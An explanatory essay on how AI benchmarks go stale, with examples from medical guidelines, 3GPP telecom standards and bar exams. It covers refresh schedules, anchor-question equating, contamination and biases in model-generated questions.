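A topic can also become less relevant to practice while a benchmark's answers about it stay correct. In 2025, the European guideline on advanced bladder cancer dropped the drug sacituzumab govitecan after its American approval for that disease was withdrawn. The answer to a question about how the drug works hasn't changed, but doctors who treat bladder cancer now have little reason to ask it. Older benchmarks also miss new topics. A telecoms benchmark from 2022 has no questions on features standardised in 2025, even if its existing answers are still accurate.

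These changes distort a score in different ways. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions on established, current topics right. If a tenth of the benchmark covers obsolete equipment, and the model gets 90% of those questions right, its score rises to 72%. This is a mix error, because obsolete equipment should not count towards the score. If a tenth of the field's current work is new and the benchmark has no questions on it, the model's true score could be between 63% and 73%. A stale question has a wrong answer in the answer key, which reweighting cannot correct. Rechecking the whole key would find the stale questions but not the missing topics.

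### How stale answers change scores

Suppose 5% of a benchmark's still-correct answers go out of date each year. After three years, 0.95³ or 85.7% of the answers remain correct. A model with perfect, up-to-date knowledge can then score at most 85.7%, because it gets no credit for giving the new answer where the benchmark still has the old one.

A model with outdated knowledge doesn't have this problem. For example, suppose model X answers 90% of the questions correctly by today's standards, and none of its wrong answers match the old ones. Model Y would have answered 85% correctly three years ago and hasn't been updated since.

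| | Model X (current knowledge) | Model Y (three-year-old knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the old answer key | 77.2% | 85.0% |
| Score with a corrected key | 90.0% | 72.9% |

Y scores almost eight points higher than X on the old key, although X is really 17 points better. X would still have led by half a point after one year but trailed by nearly four by the second year. A developer who tests an updated model on an old benchmark could therefore see the score fall and wrongly conclude that the update had failed.

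### The same replies under old and new guidelines

TempoMed-Bench, released in May 2026, consists entirely of medical questions whose answers have changed. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built it from successive versions of clinical guidelines:

1. They searched PubMed Central for articles with "guideline" in the title or the article type, and found 23,195.
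2. A language model picked out the guidelines that professional societies had issued and looked for earlier versions by the same society on the same topic. With the help of PubMed's lists of similar articles, this produced 3,411 sequences of versions.
3. Where they had the full texts, a model extracted recommendations that differed between the newest version and an older one. A second model checked the differences, which left 721.
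4. A model turned each difference into a multiple-choice question. The options were the new recommendation, the old one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

Each question names the year of the guideline it asks about. The table shows how five of the 14 models answered when the question named the newest version.

| Model | Chose the new recommendation | Chose the old recommendation | Everything else |
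|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 47.5% |

If the answer key came from the older guidelines, the same replies would rank Llama 3.2 3B first among the 14 models and GPT-5 thirteenth. The effect would be much smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because most of its answers would still be right. Language models did the extracting, checking and question-writing for TempoMed-Bench, so some of its own answers may be wrong.

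All the models did worse on newer guidelines. The decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that training data contains fewer mentions of recent recommendations than of long-established ones. If so, replacing old questions with current ones will tend to lower scores even when the models have not changed.

A builder could try to prevent staleness by writing the date into the question. The answer to "What did the 2018 guideline recommend?" will never change. But such a question gradually becomes a test of medical history, which models are bad at. When Guan and colleagues asked about the older guideline instead of the newest, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. GPT-5 dropped from 79.7% to 37.7%. (The 79.7% is higher than the figure in the table, apparently because it leaves out invalid replies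 and "I don't know".)

In another test, they asked five models whether they agreed with each guideline's old and new recommendations, for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time for only 3.6% of the guidelines, apparently two out of 55. Specifying the year in a question keeps its answer key valid, but a wrong answer may mean only that the model has confused the years.

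### Liver cancer and lung cancer

MedGUIDE, a benchmark that tests treatment decisions, has become outdated faster in some areas than in others. Its answer key follows the 2024 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. Experts working with Huang and colleagues compared its answers for two cancers with the latest guidelines. The liver-cancer guideline changes one to three times a year, and 92.2% of the liver-cancer answers were still correct. The guideline for non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, goes through four to six versions a year, and only 43.8% of those answers were still correct.

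If about two years separate the two sets of guidelines, liver-cancer answers became outdated at roughly 4% a year and lung-cancer answers at roughly 34%. The 5% in the earlier example is therefore realistic for some subjects and far too low for others. In a benchmark with equal numbers of questions on the two cancers, 68% of the answers would still be right after those two years, but the share would be much higher for liver cancer and much lower for lung cancer.

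To study how to teach a model new medical knowledge, Huang and colleagues at the medical arm of the Chinese company iFlytek trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 2,530 exercises based on the 2026 guidelines. They wrote the exercises in four formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They also built SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 questions on cancer staging, from the records of an American cancer registry. Each question describes a patient and leaves out one part of the staging for the model to work out. Physicians reviewed all 3,200 candidate questions and rejected 38%.

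| Version of Qwen3-4B | Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | Lung cancer, MedGUIDE | Lung cancer, SEER-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 63.1% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Matching several cases to a shared list of answers | 82.1% | 23.2% | 58.4% |
| Choosing all the correct options | 72.6% | 24.7% | 56.5% |
| Filling in a blank | 66.4% | 28.7% | 55.1% |
| Short answers | 67.9% | 26.8% | 53.2% |

Training on current guidelines raised the scores on liver cancer, where the answer key is mostly valid, and lowered them on lung cancer, where most of the key is outdated. Four other updating methods, two that supplied the model with documents and two that edited its stored knowledge, also lowered its lung-cancer score on MedGUIDE. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the eight updated versions scored below the original, while the fill-in-the-blank version rose from 36.4%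 to 42.4%.

The fall in scores on MedGUIDE's lung-cancer questions is consistent with the models having learned the new answers, but SEER-Bench supports this less strongly than it appears to in the table. It tests staging rather than the treatment decisions in MedGUIDE, and its registry data covers diagnoses only up to 2023, before the new lung-cancer staging took effect. Huang and colleagues classify just 2.5% of the cases as ones whose stage would change under an earlier rule. The updated models may therefore have become better at staging in general. A more direct test would be to correct MedGUIDE's lung-cancer answer key and mark the same replies again.

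Only 43.8% of the answers to the lung-cancer questions are still right, so a fully up-to-date model could score no higher than that. Yet some larger models scored far higher, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.1% and GPT-5.4 at 82.1%. If the experts' audit is correct, Gemini gave the outdated answer to at least 73% of the questions with outdated answers. It may have learned the older guidelines better than the new ones, or it may have seen MedGUIDE's answers in training. Some of the old answers may still be acceptable even though the guideline has changed. Under any of these explanations, Gemini's score is not evidence that it knows how to treat lung cancer today.

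### Telecoms standards and bar exams

In telecoms, missing topics seem to be a bigger problem than changed answers. The standards for mobile networks come from 3GPP, a global partnership that publishes them in numbered releases. TeleCom-Bench, which Xiao and colleagues published in May 2026, has 4,043 questions on 3GPP protocols. They cover Releases 15 to 17, while the timetable in 3GPP's *Releases* runs to Release 20:

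| Release | End date | Covered by TeleCom-Bench's protocol questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | June 2019 | Yes |
| 16 | July 2020 | Yes |
| 17 | June 2022 | Yes |
| 18 | June 2024 | No |
| 19 | December 2025 | No |
| 20 | June 2027 (planned) | No |

The newest release covered by these questions was almost four years old when the benchmark came out. According to FirstNet Authority's *3GPP completes Release 19 while progress begins 6G work*, 3GPP declared Release 19 frozen in December 2025, so no functions can be added to it. The gap will soon widen, as 3GPP (2026) plans to freeze the detailed protocols of Release 20 in March 2027. The protocols of Release 21, which will specify 6G, are scheduled for December 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21*.

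Older 3GPP releases remain valid when a new one comes out. 3GPP runs its releases in parallel to give manufacturers a stable basis for their products, so an engineer may need to know Release 16 for years after Release 19 appears. But answers about an old release can change, because 3GPP expects many corrections for at least two years after a release's end date.

A question about 3GPP telecoms standards may have several right answers if it doesn't name a release. Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *MM-Telco* that general-purpose models often mix up knowledge from different releases. Their benchmark covers only Release 17, although they published it 17 months after the end of Release 18. They plan to keep updating it.

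The mobile industry's trade association also runs a collection of telecoms benchmarks, which GSMA (2025) launched in February 2025. The second version has five datasets, and their content is likely to age at different speeds:

- TeleMath tests engineering calculations, which change little.
- 3GPP-TSG asks which working group is responsible for an excerpt from a 3GPP document. The answer should stay the same unless the groups reorganise.
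- TeleQnA, which Maatouk and colleagues published in October 2023, predates the end of Release 18.
- TeleLogs tests the diagnosis of faults in 5G networks, so it will need new cases as equipment changes.
- TeleYAML asks a model to turn a request into a network configuration that follows a fixed format. Its answers can become invalid when the format changes.

In its account of this second version, the GSMA does not say which 3GPP releases the version covers or give a schedule for updating it. TechAfrica News (2026) reported that the leaderboard had grown to seven benchmarks by March 2026. Adding datasets can fill gaps in coverage but does not correct outdated answers in the existing ones.

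Legal benchmarks can be decades out of date. The released American bar exam questions in Bar Exam QA date from 1972 to 1998. Some of them cover evidence, but Congress did not enact the Federal Rules of Evidence until 1975, and the rule on expert witnesses changed in 2000 and again in 2023. An old answer can still be right, because many principles of contract and property law have hardly changed since the 1970s. A lawyer would have to review the individual questions to establish how many are out of date.

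### A refresh procedure

Four-fifths of the medical benchmarks in the MedCheck audit had no clear maintenance plan. A workable plan needs five steps:

1. Tag each question with its source, the version of the source and the passage that supports the answer.
2. Watch the source for new versions.
3. Flag every question whose supporting passage has changed.
4. Have experts recheck the flagged questions.
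5. Correct the answer, retire the question or replace it, and publish a record of the change.

The tags greatly reduce the work in the later steps. *OTel* describes the 3GPP specifications as running to hundreds of thousands of pages, so nobody could reread them all for each refresh, but their version numbers help identify which documents to check. In version 17.4.0 of a specification, 17 is the release. The middle number goes up when 3GPP makes a technical change. The last number normally goes up only for editorial changes that can't affect the meaning, though 3GPP also raises it when it has to repair a faulty new version. Software could therefore flag the questions based on a document when 17.5.0 replaces 17.4.0, and usually ignore 17.4.1. An annex to each specification lists every change.

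An answer can also depend on a passage that the question does not cite, such as a definition in another document. Kumar and colleagues organised the 3GPP specifications as a network in which each subclause links to the documents it mentions. They used the network to write questions, but a benchmark builder could use one to trace which answers a changed definition might affect. For medical guidelines, a language model could compare the old and new versions, as in the third step of TempoMed-Bench.

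Experts need to recheck the flagged questions because many of the answers will still be right. Huang and colleagues describe a MedGUIDE question about a man treated for liver cancer whose latest scan and blood test are clear. The new guideline defines the high-risk group differently, but the next step is still to repeat both tests in six months. Ideally, the experts work out the answer from the current source before they see the stored one, so the old answer doesn't influence them.

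Language models with search tools are not yet a safe substitute for these experts. Guan and colleagues tried two search tools with GPT-5. One raised its accuracy on the newest recommendations from 79.7% to 85.3%, and the other lowered it to 76.6%. In one case, a model retrieved the right guideline but still answered incorrectly, probably because its search also returned conflicting pages. Both tools were off-the-shelf, and all the questions were about changed recommendations, so a system built for checking answers might do better.

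After the recheck, the builder can correct a stale question if it still matters and has one clear answer. Questions on topics that are no longer part of practice should be removed. If a question is no longer usable but its topic still matters, the builder can preserve the target mix by replacing it with a new question from the same category. If the builder has kept the models' replies to a multiple-choice question, they can be rescored with a corrected key without running the models again. Replacing or adding questions makes new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

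Flags also miss some stale questions, so the experts should check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose software flags 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions, and experts recheck those 200 and a random 100 of the remaining 800. If none of the 100 is stale, the stale share of the unflagged questions is probably below 3%, because a 3% share would produce at least one stale question in about 95% of such samples. If the experts find four, there are probably around 32 among the 800, and the tags need improvement.

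None of these checks will reveal a topic that the benchmark has no questions on. To find one, a builder has to read the summary of each new release or guideline, or ask people in the field what they now work on. GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap* invites telecoms operators to submit real use cases, which the association's community then turns into benchmarks. Operators will probably submit the problems they find most pressing, so the submissions are better for discovering new topics than for deciding what share of the questions each topic should get.

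### How often to refresh

The right interval depends on how fast answers go stale and how many stale answers the builder will accept. If a share *r* of the valid answers goes stale each year, the stale share reaches a limit *L* after

*t* = ln(1 − *L*) / ln(1 − *r*) years

If at most 5% of answers may be out of date, the rates of change from MedGUIDE allow about 15 months between checks for liver cancer and about six weeks for lung cancer. But answers change when a new guideline appears, which happens every two or three months for lung cancer. It would therefore make sense to recheck the lung-cancer questions after every new version and the liver-cancer questions once a year. The benchmark's builder could withdraw wrong answers immediately and add new questions in a yearly edition.

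Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also chose yearly updates for *EvoBrowseComp*, a benchmark of AI agents that search the web. It has 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, each with an answer based on information that first appeared in 2026. Software finds recent facts, checks them against other websites and combines them into questions that take several searches to answer.

The paper gives two reasons for not updating the benchmark more often. New facts are scarce on the web compared with old ones, so a shorter interval would leave too little material for complex questions. Generating the questions also takes a lot of computing and searching. The first set took about 40,000 GPU hours, or 50 for each question kept, and more than 120,000 searches and page visits. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes refreshing the benchmark as low-cost, which is true only of human labour.

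In each yearly update, the best available models will answer the existing questions without web access, and Wang and colleagues will remove those that most of the models get right. The software will then write new questions from more recent facts.

This procedure mainly protects against contamination, and its first step could preserve stale questions. Suppose a question asks who runs a company that has since changed its chief executive. Models that give the new name will fail the question, so it will look like one they cannot yet answer. A benchmark of changing facts therefore needs a separate check of its stored answers.

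Automatic replacement also introduces new faults. When people reviewed 400 of the questions, 87.8% had correct evidence, clear wording and an answer that followed from the evidence. The other 12.2% had at least one fault, though not necessarily a wrong answer. If 5% of its questions went out of date each year, a benchmark would take more than two years to have that many outdated questions. For a slowly changing subject, regenerating every question each year could do more harm than leaving most of them unchanged.

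### Leaving out fast-changing topics

Some builders avoid having to update their benchmarks by choosing subjects that hardly change. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions that depend on complete lists, such as the 88 official constellations. It excludes disputed subjects and "rapidly evolving scientific hypotheses" to keep the answers stable and the results reproducible. This suits a test of whether a model can recall a whole list and reason about it, because a changing list would make the results harder to interpret.

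In a specialised benchmark, the same choice would cause selection bias if models did worse on fast-changing topics, and there is some evidence that they do. Before any update, Qwen3-4B got 54.5% of SEER-Bench cases right when the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, and 62.6% when they had changed less often. Training with the most successful format raised the scores to 62.4% and 68.9%, leaving a gap of 6.5 points. The two groups of cases may also differ in other ways. For example, rules that change often could be more complicated.

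Suppose fast-changing topics make up 30% of a field, and a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on them and 80% of the rest. The model would score 80% on a benchmark that leaves those topics out, but 74% across the whole field. The benchmark's answers would stay correct for years, so a reader checking them would find no sign that 30% of the field is missing.

A builder who wants both stability and coverage can publish the fast-changing topics as a separate part, with its own date and refresh schedule. If that is too expensive, they can at least state which topics are missing and roughly how much of the field those topics represent. Readers could then calculate the range of possible true scores, as with any category that has no questions.

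## How can questions be added without losing comparison with earlier scores?

Adding questions to a benchmark changes its mix and its difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80% on a medical benchmark of 1,000 questions. The builders then add 200 questions on a new kind of treatment, and the model gets half of them right. Its score falls to 75%, although the model hasn't changed. That 75% can't be compared directly with another model's score from the previous year, because the two scores come from different tests.

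If all the old questions are still valid, the builders can report scores on them separately. Comparison is harder when old questions must be removed because they are out of date or have leaked into training data. Examiners who test people have to write a new paper for every sitting, and they solved this problem long ago by repeating some questions from earlier papers.

### Anchor questions and equating

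Anchor questions stay the same from one version of a test to the next. Test equating uses them to work out how much of a change in scores comes from the test and how much from the test-takers. In this invented example, model X took version 1 of a benchmark and a newer model, Y, took version 2:

| | Version taken | Score on that version | Score on the shared anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 | 80% | 75% |
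| Model Y | 2 | 76% | 81% |

Model X's overall score on version 1 is four points higher than model Y's on version 2, but the two versions share only some of their questions. On the questions that both models answered, Y leads by six points. Version 2 is therefore probably harder than version 1, and Y is probably the better model.

A rough calculation shows how much harder version 2 is. Test designers usually work with log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), because a gain of six points is a larger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle. On the anchors, X's log-odds are 1.10 and Y's are 1.45, a difference of 0.35. Adding 0.35 to X's log-odds on version 1 gives 1.74, so Y would have scored about 85% on version 1. Similarly, X would score about 69% on version 2. This calculation treats all the questions in a set as equally difficult, whereas a testing body would estimate the difficulty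 of each one.

*Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating* (2024) describes an anchor score as a noisy measure of ability and warns that equating may not fully adjust for real differences if the noise is large. With 100 anchors, the six-point gap between X and Y has a standard error of up to 5.8 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 anchors, the standard error would be at most 2.9 points.

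The anchors also have to resemble the rest of the benchmark. If they all concerned acute care, a new model that was unusually good at acute care would look better overall than it is, and the new version would look harder than it is. The anchors' difficulty should also be stable. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* linked English questions to their translations. Its anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. A builder who links yearly versions could similarly choose the questions whose difficulty has changed least over time, after checking that their answers are still right.

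A builder can also fix the difficulty of a whole bank of questions in advance. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) does this with nine reference models, which answered every question 40 times. When a new model answers questions from the bank, only its ability has to be estimated. New questions are added to the scale after the same nine models have answered them. This works as long as new models are about as able as the reference models. If none of the nine ever gets a new question right, it is very hard for them, but its place on the scale can't be estimated.

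### When a model has seen the anchors

Anchors stay in use for years, so public ones have more time than other questions to end up in training data. This favours newer models. Suppose Y would get 73% of the anchors right without memorisation, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. Its score rises to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.73, or 81%, as in the table. Y would then be slightly worse than X, and version 2 would be barely harder than version 1.

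Running X on version 2 can distinguish these two explanations, which the table alone cannot do. X should score about 69% if Y's anchor score is genuine, and about 78% if memorisation inflated it.

Keeping the anchors private makes contamination less likely, but testing a commercial model over the internet still means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Outsiders also cannot check private anchors for mistakes. One compromise is to publish half of the anchors and keep a matched half private. If a model does much better on the public half and older models do not, it has probably seen the public questions.

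### Rerunning old models

Rerunning old models can replace anchor questions. If the same models answer both versions of the benchmark, any difference between their two scores comes from the versions, apart from random variation between runs. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calls this common-person linking and says it suits language models particularly well. A model can answer every question in every version, which people taking exams can rarely do, and it doesn't remember the previous version, provided nobody trains it in between. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) extends the idea by using models' published scores to place entirely different benchmarks on one scale of ability.

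The main obstacles are that companies withdraw old models and that some tests are expensive to run. *Agents' Last Exam* is a benchmark of long professional tasks, such as simulating how plastic fills a mould. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built it, report that running the public tasks cost about $570 for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and $2,400 for Claude Code with Fable 5.

An old model doesn't need to answer every question, however. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent whose developers retested it after each change. The full test had 519 questions and took about three hours. A random sample of 200 questions estimated the full score with an average error of 1.79 percentage points. A method that chose each question based on the agent's previous answers reduced the error to 1.03 points, but it relies on results from hundreds of earlier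 runs, which don't exist for new questions. A random sample within each category is therefore more practical for linking a new version of the benchmark to an old one.

### Frozen versions and rolling windows

Many builders avoid equating by never comparing scores across versions. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers and phones, will release its tasks in fixed sets of 300, labelled v1, v2 and so on. Every result names its version, so comparisons always involve the same tasks. Each version is designed to be harder than the last, with longer workflows and more applications, so if the best score is 40% on v1 and 35% on v2, agents may still have improved a great deal. Scores from yearly versions are also an unreliable measure of progress, even if the builders do not try to make each version harder.

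A rolling window scores all models on recent questions only, such as those from the past six months. Models whose training ended before the window opened cannot have memorised the answers. The comparison is fair if all models are scored on the same window, but not if each is scored on questions published after its own training cutoff, because those sets differ. Differences between scores from successive windows also reflect changes in both the models and the questions.

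Builders can add questions and still compare scores if they freeze each version of the benchmark and rerun a few old models on the new one. The old models should vary in strength, since a new version can be harder for weak models without being harder for strong ones. If those models are likely to become unavailable, private anchors, which are unpublished questions repeated in each version, also help. Whichever scheme the builders choose, they have to keep the grading the same or regrade the old answers, because a stricter grader would lower scores just as harder questions would.

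### YourBench

New questions can come from experts, from newly published cases, or from language models that read documents and write questions about them. *YourBench* (2025) presents an open-source tool for the third approach, which works as follows:

1. Software converts the documents to plain text, splits them into passages and summarises each document.
2. Several language models receive a passage and the summary. They write questions and answers, and quote the words in the passage that support each answer.
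3. The software compares each quotation with the passage, and keeps the question if the average match is above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It groups questions with nearly the same meaning and keeps one from each group. That question counts as much as the whole group did.

The fourth step sets the target mix by giving more weight to facts that appear in many models' questions, even if people in the field rarely need them. A builder who wants a different mix has to replace these weights.

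Twenty trained annotators then reviewed about 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each. They judged about 85% to be clear, sensible and answerable from the source. o3 mini's questions passed 96% of the time but covered a narrow range of topics. Qwen2.5 32B's questions were much more varied but slightly less likely to be valid on average.

The main test of YourBench was to generate questions imitating those in seven MMLU subjects, such as astronomy and anatomy, from a few Wikipedia pages per subject, at a total cost of less than $15. The new questions were harder than the originals, but the paper reports that they ranked the models in the same order on average.

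That result is less certain than it appears, because the paper describes eight models and seven subjects but calculates the perfect correlation from seven points. One model may be missing, or the points may be subject averages, which would not show how the models rank. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38. A specialised benchmark usually covers one subject, so 0.38 is the more relevant figure. Anyone who adds YourBench questions to such a benchmark should treat them as a new version rather than as interchangeable with the old questions.

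### Tests made from raw text

*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) creates test items from research papers without having a language model write them. The software extracts about 300 key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from the summaries of papers in a field. For each phrase, it finds related sentences and lists the technical terms that are common in them but not in the whole field. Each test item is a sentence cut off just before one of these terms. One ends with "involved the use of an Experience", and the model should continue with "replay" to complete the name of a training technique.

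The score depends on how highly the model ranks the correct term among all the words or word parts that could come next. On AI research, the results correlated at 0.99 with those from a benchmark based on a deep-learning textbook. The software produces the same test from the same documents, so a builder can apply identical rules to each year's papers. This method also avoids the bias that can arise when a model is tested on questions it generated.

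The method tests only whether a model can complete a sentence with the right term. A model could predict "replay" after "experience" without being able to identify when to use the technique. The scoring also requires the model's full ranking of possible next words, which companies rarely release for their commercial models. Sharma and colleagues argue that fresh documents rule out contamination, but their experiments used papers from RedPajama, a public collection made for training language models. The 0.99 figure comes from the field on which they developed the method, so anyone building a benchmark in law or medicine would need to repeat the comparison.

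### How generated questions differ from human ones

A model tends to do better on questions it wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate benchmarks in mathematics and general knowledge, and compared the results with those on MATH and MMLU-Pro. They expressed each model's score as a share of the average for all seven, so that a hard benchmark would not distort the comparison. On its own questions, a model gained an average of 10% of the seven-model average in mathematics and 6% in general knowledge.

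They then measured three possible causes separately:

| Cause of the advantage | Mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key that the model repeats | 67% | 80% |
| Topics the model is good at | 18% | 11% |
| Wording that suits the model | 15% | 9% |

Most of a model's advantage on questions it wrote comes from errors in the answer key. If the model puts a wrong answer in the key, it later gets a mark for repeating it. Having experts check the answers should therefore remove most of the advantage, though not the effects of topic and wording. The split between causes is approximate, because Yuan and colleagues used o3-mini in place of human annotators to measure the effect of topic.

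They also had the seven models pool their topics, reword each other's questions and compare their answers. The software then gave less weight to benchmarks that disagreed with the rest. The average correlation with the human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. This method would not remove errors that all the models share, which are most likely in specialised fields where every model has learned from the same few sources.

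The advantage can be large enough to change which model comes first. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test and grade the results. On average, each of the three ranked itself first. The advantage was smaller when an independent program graded the results, so it came partly from the texts and partly from the grading.

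Xu and colleagues trace the first part to repetitive writing. Each model's texts resembled one another even on different topics, and their vocabulary was less varied than in human texts. The test involved languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, where these patterns were strongest. The same might happen in a narrow technical field, but they did not test that.

Generated questions are often harder, but, as in FinExam-10K, some of the difficulty may come from faulty questions. If 15% of a set's questions are faulty, a model that gets 80% of the sound ones right and guesses among four options on the faulty ones will score about 72%.

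### LiveMedBench and LiveClin

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online communities where doctors answer medical questions. Language models extract each case, compare the doctor's advice with published evidence and turn it into a grading rubric. The benchmark had 2,756 cases in English and Chinese at the time of the paper. Of the 38 models tested, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training cutoff (or after their release, if the cutoff was unknown) than on the full set.

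Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical documents:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0% | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

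They attribute the lower scores to contamination and outdated knowledge. But the January cases could also have been harder or come from a different mix of specialties, and the paper's main text describes no anchor questions that would rule this out. The documents helped every model, which is consistent with missing knowledge, but the models had them only for the January cases and might have gained as much on older ones.

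A better test would include a model trained after January 2026. If that model also did worse on the January cases, they are probably harder than the earlier ones. Until such a model is tested, the January column can be used to compare the six models with one another, but the drop in scores from the first column to the second does not measure contamination, and a future rise would not by itself show progress.

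*LiveClin* controls the mix of cases more tightly. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) plan to release a new edition every six months, based on recently published case reports. The first has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions, with a target of 20 cases from each of 72 disease groups. If later editions keep this target, a surge of reports about one disease will not change the balance between groups, though the difficulty within each group can still change.

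OpenAI's o3 wrote LiveClin's questions, and 239 physicians checked them at a cost of about $42,000. Wang and colleagues report that this process produced more challenging questions than physicians working alone. It may also have favoured o3, which is among the best-scoring models. The physicians' checks should have removed most wrong answers, but the content and wording of the questions still came from o3.

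In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points lower on cases published after its training cutoff. As with LiveMedBench, contamination, outdated knowledge and harder cases could each explain part of the drop. Running a few fixed models on every edition of the benchmark would help separate these causes.

### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam has 1,490 tasks, of which 150 are public, 1,017 are private and 323 await a final check. The builders plan to periodically retire public tasks and replace them with private ones. This limits contamination, but scores could also rise if the new tasks are easier.

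To check whether the public tasks represent the whole pool, Sun and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on every task. Its pass rates on the public tasks and on the full pool had a correlation of 0.89 across groups of related fields. They take this as confirmation, but a high correlation shows only that the same fields were easy or hard in both. The agent's pass rate was higher on the full pool because the public set contains all of the hardest tier and the private tasks include a larger share of easier ones.

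Suppose the builders replaced 20 of the 38 hardest public tasks with private tasks from the easiest tier. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the hardest tasks and 38.1% of the easiest, so it would pass about eight more tasks. Its overall pass rate would rise from 24% to about 29% even though the agent had not changed.

Replacing each retired task with one from the same field and tier would prevent this at first. However, the easiest tier is defined as tasks that current agents can partly complete. If the builders keep using that definition, they will add harder and harder tasks to the tier, and its pass rate could stay near 40% for years while agents get much better.
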